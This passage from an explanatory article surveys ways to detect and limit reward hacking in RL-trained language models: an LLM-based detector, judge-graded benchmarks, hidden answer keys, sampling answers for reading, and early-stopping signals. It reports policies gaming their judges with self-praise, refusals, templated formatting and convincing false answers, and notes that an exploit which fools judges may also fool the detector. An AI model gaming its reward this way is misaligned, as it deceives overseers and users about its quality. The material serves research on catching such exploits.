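Its best version was off by 120 steps in total across the six runs. The fixed-format run accounts for 82 of these, but exploitation developed gradually in that run, and the estimate still fell within the onset range. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. A simpler monitor, which judged three answers from each of 16 steps separately, missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help. A steady increase in friendly closing phrases across training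 looks abnormal, even though a single such phrase looks normal.

The detector sometimes identified when an exploit began but misdescribed the exploit. Another version of it identified when self-praise began on the health prompts to within one step, but described the exploit as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that description would have fixed the wrong problem. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The detector is also a language model that reads the policy's answers, so an exploit that fools judges might fool it too.

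### Benchmarks and answer keys

A benchmark graded by a model can reveal exploitation if the grader doesn't make the same mistakes as the training judge. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench using rubrics written by physicians, and its scores showed the decline even though both models come from OpenAI.

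But benchmarks can also reward exploitation. Wang and colleagues compared two policies trained to follow instructions, one without a planted bias and one that had learned to praise itself. The self-praising policy scored lower on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Arena-Hard doesn't always favour self-praise, though, since the self-praising policy trained on health prompts scored lower on it.

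A hidden answer key doesn't depend on any judge's opinion, but it covers only tasks that have correct answers. A developer training a writing model could include some maths problems and check the policy's answers against the key. This would reveal exploits that the policy uses on every kind of prompt, but it would miss a policy that solves the maths problems honestly and exploits the judge by refusing to write essays.

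### Reading the answers

Reading samples was how Liu and colleagues discovered that their Llama policy's high scores came from refusals. A reader doesn't need to know the exploit in advance, but must happen to see it. If a share p of the answers contain an exploit, the chance of seeing at least one in n random samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit appears in half of a policy's answers, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include it. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including an exploit that appears in 1% of answers, but only a 10% chance if it appears in 0.1%. Reading the highest-scoring answers improves the odds, because successful exploits should be most common there.

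People can also largely agree on how strongly a feature shows in an answer. Five of the researchers behind the planted-bias experiments each read 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from, and rated the feature as absent, weak or dominant. All five gave the same rating to 85 answers, and only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant" ratings. But they knew which feature to look for, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have noticed an unknown exploit.

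Plausible errors are harder to spot. A reader has to redo the arithmetic to notice a wrong sum at the end of an otherwise good solution. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can teach models to write convincing but false answers. Human readers therefore need time, and often expertise, to check answers reliably.

### When to stop training

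Without true labels, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, and the checkpoint with the highest reward is usually one of the last. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's score peaked at the final checkpoint or the one before it. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

Stopping training at a fixed step doesn't solve the problem, because the panel's score peaks at different steps for different policies. On the medical prompts, it peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, 200 for the 14-billion one and 400 for the 32-billion one. Stopping when a second judge's score falls works only if that judge gives lower scores as the responses get worse. With the teacher as the second judge, this rule would never have stopped the training of Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, because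 the teacher's score kept rising.

The researchers behind the panel study also propose a signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 evaluation prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

gap = average over tokens of [log p(token without the rubric) − log p(token with the rubric)]

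If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, it contributes −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. If the policy instead learns to satisfy the judge in other ways, the gap stops closing or widens again.

In each of the four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the signal's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest reward. But the signal tracks how well answers satisfy the rubric, so it can't measure anything the rubric leaves out. It also requires a rubric for each prompt, which most of Liu and colleagues' judges didn't use. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

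Developers can also limit the harm from stopping training too late. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that satisfying a given criterion isn't rewarded every time. For their largest policy on the science benchmark, this hardly changed the peak of Claude's score but reduced the later fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.
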